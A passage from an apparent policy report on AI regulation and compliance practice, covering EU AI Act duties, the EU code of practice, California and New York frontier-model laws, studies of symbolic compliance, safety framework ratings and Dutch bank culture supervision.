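The fundamental rights impact assessment gives some deployers a reason to revisit such decisions. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry one out for most uses listed in Annex III. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that deployers who use high-risk AI to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices must do so too. The city must therefore assess its fraud tool, but a private employer that buys a hiring tool does not have to, even though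 a biased hiring tool can deprive people of their livelihood.

Before using the tool, the city must identify the specific risks to the people the tool is likely to affect and plan what to do if those risks occur. The July amendment lets the city refer to, or copy from, the assessment it already makes under data protection law. The amendment also requires the AI Office to develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify the task. This saves work, but an official who mostly copies may overlook harms that have little to do with data, such as a household losing its rent money even though the city handled its personal information correctly.

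Article 27 does not forbid a deployer to proceed after a bad assessment, though equality or data protection law might. After the city signs the contract, it can still raise the threshold but may not be able to make the company retrain the model. The best evidence that the assessment influenced the decision would be a draft from before the purchase and a change that resulted from it, such as a different threshold or a second check of each flag.

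### Reasons and authority

The EU's code of practice regulates the release decision more directly than the rules for high-risk systems do. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or attackers bypass the safeguards.

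Measure 4.2 then allows a company to proceed only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so a company cannot wait until launch to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

Defining tiers in advance seems to constrain companies less than CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests. CSET considers it critical because companies then can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. But a company may update its safety framework at any time, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can at least see from this record when a commitment has become weaker.

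Under Measure 7.2, the company's report to the AI Office must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks. It must also describe how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Listing these conditions is hard for a confident manager, because she has to write down how she could be wrong. If one of them occurs, the company must update the report.

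The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must supply its reasons without delay. The AI Office therefore supervises releases without approving them in advance.

At least once a year after a release, the company must also assess whether it has followed its own framework and list any departures, with reasons. Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft launched a model in India before the safety board had reviewed it. If a company's framework required that review, the company would have to list such a launch by a partner as a departure. Staff who have to explain each departure may find it harder to see departures as normal.

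Measure 8.1 divides responsibility among four roles. A signatory that follows the arrangement below, to the extent appropriate to its risks, is presumed to comply:

| Role | Who holds it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Oversees how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | Executives such as the head of research or product | Manage the risks their own work creates |
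| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or products | Supports and checks the risk owners |
| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit | Tells the board or independent body whether the system works |

This arrangement gives the chief risk officer an independence that NASA's safety engineers lacked. Measure 8.2 also requires management to make sure these roles get suitable resources. But neither measure gives the risk officer a veto. A head of product who sincerely judges a risk acceptable can overrule her, and the company still complies if it can justify that judgement to the AI Office.

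The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary and states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Kodama and Chen note that companies that decline to sign the code, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act and may receive more requests for information.

### Protection for people who object

Rules about who decides are of little use if employees who see a danger are afraid to report it. SB 53 protects California-based employees who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. Their employers may not retaliate if they report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or a colleague with authority over the problem. Large developers must also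 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update each person who uses it monthly on the company's response.

California law separately protects all employees who report a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, so this protection extends to employees who report a breach of the framework. They have less to report if the framework is vague.

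In Europe, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has also given enforceable protection to staff whose contracts fall under EU law. The code's lead drafters wanted the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports, and the office now runs an online reporting tool.

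These rules protect people who report catastrophic danger or lawbreaking much better than people who think a lawful decision is wrong. Suppose the data scientist believes the fraud tool's threshold is unfair. She can't report a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements before they apply, though she might have a complaint under data protection law. If her manager merely stops inviting her to meetings, she may struggle to prove retaliation.

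### Fines and liability

Fines can change a company's incentives before any harm occurs. For most breaches, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

In the eight-week example, the company that bore a fifth of the harm would gain €10 million by skipping the tests. If it had a one in ten chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed €100 million to outweigh that gain. Under the 3% limit, a fine can be that large only if the company's turnover exceeds about €3.3 billion. For most companies, a higher chance of detection matters at least as much as a higher maximum fine.

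The European Union's July amendment also lets a company offer commitments when it is under investigation for an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly. The office may declare these commitments binding and enforce them with fines. This is close to Parker's idea, since the company proposes its own remedy and the state holds it to the proposal.

Liability covers harms that no inspector looked for, but it has gaps. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A claimant who loses a month's benefits but suffers no such damage has to rely on other law, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

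### California and New York

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate mostly the same companies in similar ways. Most of the details below come from Kodama and Chen, while those about New York's penalties and supervisor come from the governor's announcement when she signed the bill in December 2025.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
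| Main duty of large developers | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | Similar, but the framework must contain more detail |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |

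Neither law sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. Under SB 53, a developer can face a fine for releasing a dangerous model that it had promised to withhold, so a careful lawyer might advise a company to promise less. New York requires more detail, which should make it harder for companies to be vague. The EU code goes further by requiring its signatories to adopt and defend criteria for acceptable risk.

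A large developer has revenue of more than $500 million, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The company in the eight-week example would still skip the tests even if it were certain to pay that amount. The laws' effect probably depends more on publicity and on the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk than on the fines.

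One California duty applies to decisions made long before a launch. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But both states' laws concern catastrophes, so they would not help claimants whom a fraud detector wrongly flags.

### Can a law require a mindset?

Measure 8.3 of the EU code, on promoting a "healthy risk culture", comes closest to a duty about how developers think. It gives seven examples of what such a culture looks like:

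- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can openly challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Risk assessors have the independence and incentives to give an unbiased opinion.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
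- It doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities.

These are indicators, and the code does not require a company to meet every one. Some, such as the annual reminder, are easy to fake or satisfy. The reporting channel is more informative but ambiguous, because a company with no reports may have no problems or may have frightened its staff out of reporting them.

Surveys can mislead too. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom test models for dangerous abilities. If 92% of the others feel comfortable raising concerns but only 40% of the testers do, the company can truthfully report that 89% of its employees feel comfortable. A regulator should ask for the testers' answers separately, along with the share of each team that replied.

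The US standards agency, NIST, uses bolder language in its voluntary risk management framework, which it is now revising. The outcomes listed in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) include policies that foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in people who design, develop, deploy and use AI. Taken literally, "safety-first" would rule out almost any release, since not releasing is nearly always safer. The European code, which companies use to show that they comply with a binding law, is worded more cautiously and requires a "reasoned and balanced approach".

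NIST's *Govern*, a guide to putting the framework into practice, suggests that an organisation might foster this mindset by involving legal and risk staff from the start of design and rewarding critical thinking. It also suggests "effective challenge", in which experts question important decisions and have enough authority to change them. The authority is essential, because the intern who had to prove that his company was losing money could also ask questions but lacked the authority to change decisions. However, the guide's documentation questions mostly concern whether the organisation has recorded its tests and published procedures for reporting incidents, so an organisation could answer yes to all of them and still ignore every objection.

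Following a few real objections from beginning to end would give better evidence. An investigator could choose a release at random and find out who had doubts, when they raised them and who replied. She would then check whether anything changed and whether the objectors were later promoted as often as their colleagues. She could also check whether the company had set the launch date before anyone wrote the risk assessment. AI Office inspectors may question staff and record their answers when they inspect a company that the office supervises directly, so they could compare the engineers' accounts with the official file.

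A law can reasonably require a company to have a competent critic read its safety reviews. A product manager who thinks these reviews are a waste of time can still run a good one if she knows the critic will read it. The requirement would not reveal what anyone privately believes, but it doesn't need to. Requiring the manager to share the critic's concern would be impossible to enforce, and it would be odd for a state to demand it.

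### Who may weigh other people's rights

These duties all leave much to the company's judgement. Under Article 9, the software company initially decides how much risk to claimants is acceptable, and under the EU code, frontier companies define their own risk tiers. CSET points out that commercial interests could easily make companies less cautious when they have this much discretion. Companies profit from a release, while the people who bear the risk usually have no say in the decision.

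Conflict of interest is only part of the objection. Even a charity with no profit motive would lack a mandate to decide how many honest people should face an investigation so that the city can catch one more fraud. Citizens normally expect a legislature or a court to make that kind of decision and to explain it in public.

Defenders can reply that legislators have already made the largest choices by banning some uses, listing others as high-risk and naming the rights that providers must protect. Legislators could not also set a threshold for every tool in every city, so they leave some judgements to companies. The issue is then whether anyone outside the company can correct those judgements.

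Common standards would stop each company from inventing its own rules. Companies, civil society and independent experts commented on several drafts of the EU code, so it has a broader basis than a company policy. But the code only specifies which questions companies should answer, and leaves them to choose the acceptable level of risk. The expected European standard on accuracy will probably do the same. Standards will therefore make companies' reasoning easier to compare, but will not give companies the mandate they lack.

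Outside review addresses the conflict of interest more directly. Signatories of the code must generally have independent evaluators test a new frontier model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed. The AI Office sees the signatories' frameworks and reports with almost no redactions. The public sees much less, and CSET criticises the code for requiring companies to publish summaries only under limited conditions. Review also requires staff, and the code's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The July amendment promises the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget.

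For high-risk systems, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the authorities that supervise the market. An equality body could use this power to compare the fraud tool's false alarms across groups. This is a strong safeguard in principle, because such a body has no stake in the contract, but the body must first know that the tool exists and suspect a problem.

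Consulting the people affected by a system could supply information that neither the company nor the regulator has. To set a fair threshold, a data scientist needs to know whether a month without benefits is worse than five intrusive interviews, and claimants know this better than she does. The EU code mentions community consultations only as one of several ways to gather information about a risk. NIST warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people without giving them any influence. The city could reduce this danger by consulting claimants before it sets the threshold and publishing what it changed as a result. It would still have to weigh their answers against the interests of taxpayers, whom the consultation would not represent.

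A court hearing a discrimination claim can reject the provider's view that the remaining risk was acceptable, and the claimant's lawyer may find something to challenge in the records that the AI Act requires. The Act also provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. But courts act only after harm has occurred and somebody has sued.

These replies are most convincing for the fraud tool. The city council answers to voters, claimants can go to court, and the city can raise the threshold or switch the tool off. The replies are weaker for frontier models, since neither a court nor a fine can undo a catastrophe and nobody can recall open weights. There is a good case for letting a public body set the limit of acceptable risk for such models, even if companies still do the testing. To do this, the AI Office would need many more technical staff and would have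 to see each company's reasons well before launch.

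## What companies do with these duties

A legal duty affects an AI system only once somebody has turned it into work. At the company that sells the invented city's fraud tool, the duty to manage risk under Article 9 of the AI Act might change form like this:

| Stage | Form the duty takes | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Nothing yet |
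| Lawyer's memo | Keep a documented risk management system | Whose rights are at risk |
| Internal policy | Every product has a risk register, which its owner reviews each quarter | How serious a risk must be before someone acts |
| Engineering task | "Add fraud tool to risk register" | The reason for looking |
| Release check | "Risk register complete? Yes/No" | Whether anyone changed the tool |

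Everyone here acts in good faith. The lawyer writes down what an inspector could check, the policy has to fit every product the company sells, and the engineer needs a task she can finish in a week or two. But the product manager who ticks "yes" has learned nothing about the honest claimants whose payments will stop. A task such as "measure how often the tool wrongly flags disabled claimants, and don't release it above 3%" would have kept more of the duty's meaning. However, somebody would have had to choose the 3%, and neither the lawyer nor the engineer is likely to see that as her job.

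### From the statute to the engineer

Practitioners noticed the difficulty early. For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven AI practitioners in Germany in the summer of 2024, around the time the Act entered into force. One pointed out that two companies could assess the same facts and reach different results. Another wondered whether overseeing a high-risk system would mean working round the clock or glancing at a report on Mondays. A third thought developers should follow the law and leave others to define ethical values, which is hard when the law leaves the judgement to the provider.

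In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) tried to translate the Act systematically into practices for software teams. They rated all 113 articles by how much work each creates for a team, then condensed the most relevant ones into 12 items that fit existing routines, such as the checklist a piece of work must pass to count as finished. Eleven practitioners scored the items from 1 to 5. Regular human review of AI outputs received a median of 5 for clarity, relevance and feasibility. Documenting how AI had influenced the team's work received only 3 for feasibility, as did discussing new regulation at the team's regular review of its working methods. One participant objected that discussing regulation needed coordination across the whole organisation.

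The items are easier to follow than the Act, but rewording the Act can change its meaning substantially. Under the item on regulatory sandboxes (Article 57), for example, teams should deploy AI systems first "in sandbox environments before productive use". Many engineers would take this to mean an isolated test server, not a trial that a public authority supervises. Regulatory observation appears in the explanatory text, but a busy team will probably copy only the item into its checklist.

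The release check is often the least developed stage. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 professionals in early 2026. Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act at least rather important, but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six relied on documented checklists, tables or wikis. None had compliance checks in the automated pipeline that tests and releases software. Such checks can block the release of a model that fails a test without relying on somebody to open a checklist.

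The five respondents who worked in high-risk contexts scored lower on a readiness index than the other ten (40 against 60 out of 100). They may be less prepared, or more aware of how much remains to be done. With so few respondents, the gap could also be due to chance.

### A start-up works through 14 requirements

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) follows how these duties were translated into practice inside an AI start-up that makes training and support software for industry. One of the two researchers was also the company's AI governance officer, so he had access that outsiders rarely get and a professional stake in the result. None of the company's products was high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare for rules that might apply later.

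The researchers extracted 14 requirements from the Act and set aside those that mainly concern management or outside verification. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on the requirements, the most time the leadership would pay for. They worked in three groups to note what the company already did and propose actions. All eight then placed the actions on a chart of impact against effort. The researchers and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan and tasks in the company's ordinary project software.

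Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The team wanted logs anyway, because customers often described errors incompletely, so it installed one tool for both purposes. The team already met other requirements. The Act requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. An audit found that the product's names, icons and introductory messages already made this clear, so the team only had to document it.

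Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management looked like mere administration. The developers considered the documentation's benefit beyond compliance "negligible". All three duties fell in the "Money Pit" corner of the chart, which marks high effort and low impact.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos explain this pattern by saying that the developers valued duties that helped users or themselves and saw little point in those that seemed to serve auditors. Their explanation is plausible, and it is worrying for fundamental rights because risk management and data governance are meant to protect people who may be neither users nor developers. In its list of first actions, the start-up translated Article 9 into an update of its existing risk management system, and Article 10, which covers bias in data, into a data flow diagram. None of the listed actions mentions fundamental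 rights or discrimination.

That omission may do little harm at this company, which builds on other firms' models instead of training its own. But the developers of a fraud detector could sort their duties in the same way and leave out wrongly flagged claimants, who are neither their customers nor their colleagues and never file error reports.

The workshop improved attitudes. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", although seven of the eight agreed that it competes with product quality for time and resources. The participants gave these answers to a colleague who had organised the workshop and could not promise full anonymity, and the researchers tracked the follow-up work for only eight weeks. The study is therefore better evidence of how developers sort legal duties than of whether a workshop changes what they build.

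### When a structure stands in for a decision

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described symbolic compliance long before there were AI laws. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but left employers unsure what they had to do. Many set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which used a survey of 346 US organisations, Edelman argued that these structures let employers show attention to the law while leaving managers much of their old freedom. Some did change decisions, but employers could get credit for the structures even when they didn't.

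In *Working Law* (2016), she describes how personnel managers and lawyers then came to regard the structures as compliance, and how judges increasingly accepted their existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Employers so helped define the law that was supposed to bind them. The same would happen with the fraud tool if a court accepted a complete risk register as proof that the company took claimants' rights seriously.

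Ari Waldman found a similar process in privacy law. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argues that policies, impact assessments, training and audit trails often replace real protection, and that vendors contribute to this by selling software that turns legal duties into forms. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed technologists, many of whom reduced privacy to notifying users or securing data. Privacy staff seldom took part in the technologists' design work.

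Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain, and found that they had the most influence in the United States and Germany, two countries with very different laws. In both, broad duties left companies unsure what regulators would accept, and a wrong guess could harm the business. Chief executives needed someone who could judge what was safe to do, so privacy officers gained access to boards and found allies in product teams. In France and Spain, where more of the work was registering data processing and meeting detailed requirements, privacy officers tended to have less say in strategy.

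Both accounts could be true of the same company. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to privacy officers highly regarded by their peers, while Waldman spoke to the people who build products. A privacy officer may advise the chief executive every week and never meet the engineer who decides which data an app collects.

The comparison also suggests that vague law alone does not lead to symbolic compliance. In Edelman's cases, judges accepted an employer's compliance structure, so the employer could stop once it had one. In the American and German companies, a regulator might also examine what the company had done with people's data. Whether the AI Act leads to symbolic compliance will therefore depend largely on whether its inspectors accept a risk register or ask what the company changed because of it.

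*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared the personnel practices and workforces of 708 private American workplaces over three decades. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress did the most to bring women and Black men into management, while diversity training did little. If this carries over to AI, assigning responsibility, as in the EU's code of practice, should matter more than AI literacy courses.

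### Cost, overlap and unclear rules

Companies instead blame poor compliance on rules they find expensive, repetitive and hard to understand. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups and held a workshop in September and October 2025. The German AI Association supported the study, and many companies spoke under their own names, so the companies had reason to appear both responsible and overburdened. Still, several of their complaints are specific enough to judge.

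The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements, overlaps by about 90% with part of Germany's rules on risk management in banks. Tiplu, which makes medical software, wanted its existing auditor to add the AI requirements to one checklist instead of starting a second procedure. These complaints seem justified, since a customer gains nothing when a bank writes the same risk assessment twice. However, the companies are objecting to duplicate paperwork, not to the duties themselves. N26 proposed adding the Act's new requirements, such as human oversight, to the banking rules it already follows.

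Uncertainty about the duties can burden companies as much as the work of meeting them. Article 11 of the Act provides for a simplified documentation form for small firms. The form was not yet available when Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos described the start-up's efforts, so the team could not tell whether to write full documentation or wait. BMW raised the problem that a company that modifies another firm's model heavily enough can take on copyright and cybersecurity duties, but only the original developer may have the information needed to fulfil them.

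Compliance takes a larger share of small firms' revenue because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. A cost of €200,000 would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns €1 billion and 10% for one that earns €2 million. The forklift maker Jungheinrich worried less about writing 20 or 50 documents than about keeping them up to date as its systems change.

Some of the complaints are exaggerated. One interviewee twice said the Act was about a thousand pages long. It takes up 144 pages in the EU's official journal, though guidance and standards add to that. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, seven of the 15 respondents spent less than ten hours a month on mapping and checking legal obligations, though those who gave a forecast expected this to rise markedly once the Act fully applies. Civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that companies had helped cause some of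 the delays they now complained about. The groups also criticised how little of the documentation the public will ever see.

Duplicate record-keeping probably makes symbolic compliance more likely. An engineer who has to enter the same risk in three registers will copy and paste, and after a while she may stop reading what she copies.

### What developers did

The Act is rarely mentioned where developers share their work. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the public repositories that developers had created on Hugging Face by 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. It looked for the Act's name or number in documentation pages (known as cards), discussions and change records. Two people independently sorted the matches and agreed on 96% of them.

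Of more than 4.2 million cards, 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. In roughly four in five of these, the owner stated that they complied or that somebody else, such as the user, was responsible for complying. Most of these statements were a sentence or a paragraph long and dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone had complied. One owner claimed an exemption because the model's training fell below a computing threshold, which the owner attributed to the Act but which comes from non-binding guidelines.

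The figure of one in 3,000 does not measure compliance, because developers can comply without naming the Act on a card, and most models on the platform are probably too specialised to count as general-purpose. If only one model card in 1,000 belonged to a developer with duties under the Act, there would be about 2,000 such cards, and the 1,012 cards that mention the Act could include half of them.

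A study by Kapitsaki, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that 3.5% of 11,682 popular dataset cards described the source of the data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations. The Act's data rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and few developers had provided this information voluntarily.

Users of the platform could in principle report violations. They alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one person had started ten of those, and other users reported that person as spam in three of them.

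Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

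The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's score must count for more than any other factor or overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and they need not publish a reason if they decide that the tools don't. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that has no covered tool. An audit that reveals a large gap between groups might also help a rejected candidate sue, which gives an employer's lawyers a reason to read the law narrowly.

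The responsible city agency did little to find out. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because rejected candidates seldom know that a tool scored them. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of use, or about half a million dollars a year for one tool, but they hardly deter an employer who expects nobody to check. Even an employer that complies fully may keep using a tool that its audit shows to be biased, unless other discrimination law prevents it.

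The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, had larger effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones entering. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that after two years European firms had reduced the data they stored by 26% relative to comparable American firms. But *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in how many contained software that tracks users for other companies.

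These results are compatible if the GDPR made it more expensive to hold data and offer a product but rarely led anyone to examine how an app worked. Storing less data is a real change, but it doesn't show that developers weighed privacy more carefully. An app that disappeared may have exploited its users, or it may have been a hobby project whose owner didn't want to read the law. The AI Act could likewise reduce the number of hiring and benefits tools without making the remaining ones fairer.

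### Safety frameworks on paper

The most visible product of these duties at frontier companies is the published safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means it describes the practice in exemplary form. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%.

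| Part of governance | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve score at least 50% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight score 0% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven score 0% |
| Risk culture in daily work | 75% (NVIDIA) | Eight score 10% or less |
| Channels for raising concerns | 90% (Anthropic and G42) | Most score 10% or less |

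Most companies describe how they decide whether to release a model, but few describe anyone whose job is to challenge that decision. The Future of Life Institute gives examples in a comparison of eight companies' policies as of 2025. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation that the leadership can reject, though a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. Meta's framework leaves the decision to a leadership team but does not make clear who is on it. xAI's framework allows that a model's expected benefits could outweigh the risks a benchmark has identified.

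Low scores on governance are harder to excuse than low scores on risk analysis. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Banks have long had risk committees, but nobody has a mature method for estimating the risk of a frontier model.

These scores measure documents, so a company with careful habits but a short framework will score badly. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, but it lists 20 to 30 technical safety staff there and a written policy of notifying regulators when a model exceeds the limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI scored 90% for its safety advisory group, but the framework can't show whether executives wait for the group's advice. The testimony in *Musk v. Altman* concerned this kind of question about an earlier safety board.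 When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, it also broke a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

Companies also change their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, which lowered its scores. Anthropic's score predates its February 2026 revision, which removed the promise to pause unilaterally and came with a long public explanation. SaferAI itself helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third overall, which is a reason for some caution about that result.

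Ratings and laws may give companies conflicting incentives about how much to promise. SaferAI gives more points for "we will" than for "we may consider", so a company that cares about its rating has a reason to promise more. But California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise less.

### Before a law applies

Some companies change what they do before anyone can fine them. The recruitment software company Empion told Hacker and colleagues that it had started risk analyses and testing early because it expected the Act to affect its field. The owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced on Hugging Face that it had deprecated them, partly to tidy up its range and partly to "get ahead of" the Act's requirements. Customers also put pressure on companies. Tiplu reported tenders that required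 a product to meet all present and future legal requirements that might apply, which is easier to agree to than to carry out.

Other companies wait, some of them deliberately. One industrial engineering company described three options: going beyond the current requirements, waiting, or doing just enough to keep any penalty small. Some firms avoid high-risk uses, and others describe their products so that they seem less regulated. Avoidance can serve the law's purpose, as when a company drops a hiring tool it cannot show to be fair, but it can also leave a hospital without useful software because nobody can explain the rules.

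Interviews can't establish how common each response is, but evidence from the GDPR suggests that many companies wait for the deadline. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors fell by 15% in the week after the law began to apply, two years after its adoption. Their use of these suppliers had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, perhaps because no wave of fines had followed. The comparison began shortly before the deadline, so it doesn't capture changes that websites had made earlier.

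Postponing a duty can lead a company to stop preparing for it, even though the duty is still law. Suppose the fraud tool's maker could document the tool properly now for €300,000, or wait until the duty is certain and do it in a rush for €500,000. If the company sees an 80% chance that the duty will apply as written, waiting costs €400,000 on average, so it starts now. A postponement may lead it to expect further changes. If it lowers its estimate to 50%, waiting costs only €250,000 on average, so it stops work.

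Companies are less likely to put off duties that also help them. Suppose a logging system also costs €300,000 now or €500,000 later, but building it now would save €200,000 in debugging before the deadline. Its net cost now is €100,000, so the company will go ahead if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the duty will apply. If developers elsewhere think like those at the start-up, a delay will mainly stop work on risk management and data governance, the duties that matter most to a wrongly flagged claimant.

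There are still good arguments for a delay. Companies cannot follow a technical standard that does not exist, and they may have to redo documents they based on guesses. A representative of the software company SAP said that companies and regulators would use the extra time to learn from each other. However, Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, expected a postponement to ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. He thought understaffed authorities would enforce little at first anyway, so a formal delay would mainly prevent them from pursuing deliberate and very serious violations.

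A delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. Before the amendment, Empion's head of research had already complained that firms which took the Act seriously were spending heavily while others ignored it. For hiring and benefits tools, the postponement gave unprepared companies another 16 months without those costs, which gives companies that prepared early a reason to wait next time.

Both sides made these predictions before the July 2026 amendment, and there is still little evidence about its effects. Researchers could measure those effects by using work on transparency as a comparison, because the EU did not postpone most of the transparency duties. If the delay weakened preparation, companies' risk management work should have slowed relative to their transparency work after the Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Dated records of engineering tasks would show this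 better than interviews, because companies write most of them without expecting researchers to read them.

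## Supervising culture and personal accountability in banking, nuclear power and aviation

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so they provide no evidence yet on whether a regulator can improve how a company decides. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and aircraft have tried to do this for longer, often after a disaster at an organisation that already had many rules. Their methods range from sitting in on board meetings to protecting pilots who report their own mistakes.

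### Examining a bank's board

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), concluded that the crisis had more to do with how people behaved within banks than with the banks' formal structures. It hired organisational psychologists and in 2010 began to examine behaviour and culture as well as financial figures.

*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how an examination works. The examiners choose an important decision, such as buying another firm or launching a product. They survey and interview board members about how the board reached it, including how openly people spoke and what happened to contrary opinions. They also watch a board meeting and survey employees at all levels. To make the findings less subjective, colleagues who took no part in the examination challenge them before the examiners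 discuss them with the board.

DNB compares culture to an iceberg. Behaviour is the visible tip, group dynamics lie just below the surface, and mindset (deeply held beliefs and values) lies at the bottom. Examiners can observe only the behaviour and have to infer the rest. They have no official definition of a good culture, but they look for open disagreement and distrust boards that a chief executive dominates. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, published after more than 50 assessments, reports serious problems in over half of the boards. DNB chooses institutions according to risk, so that share is a poor guide to the average Dutch board.

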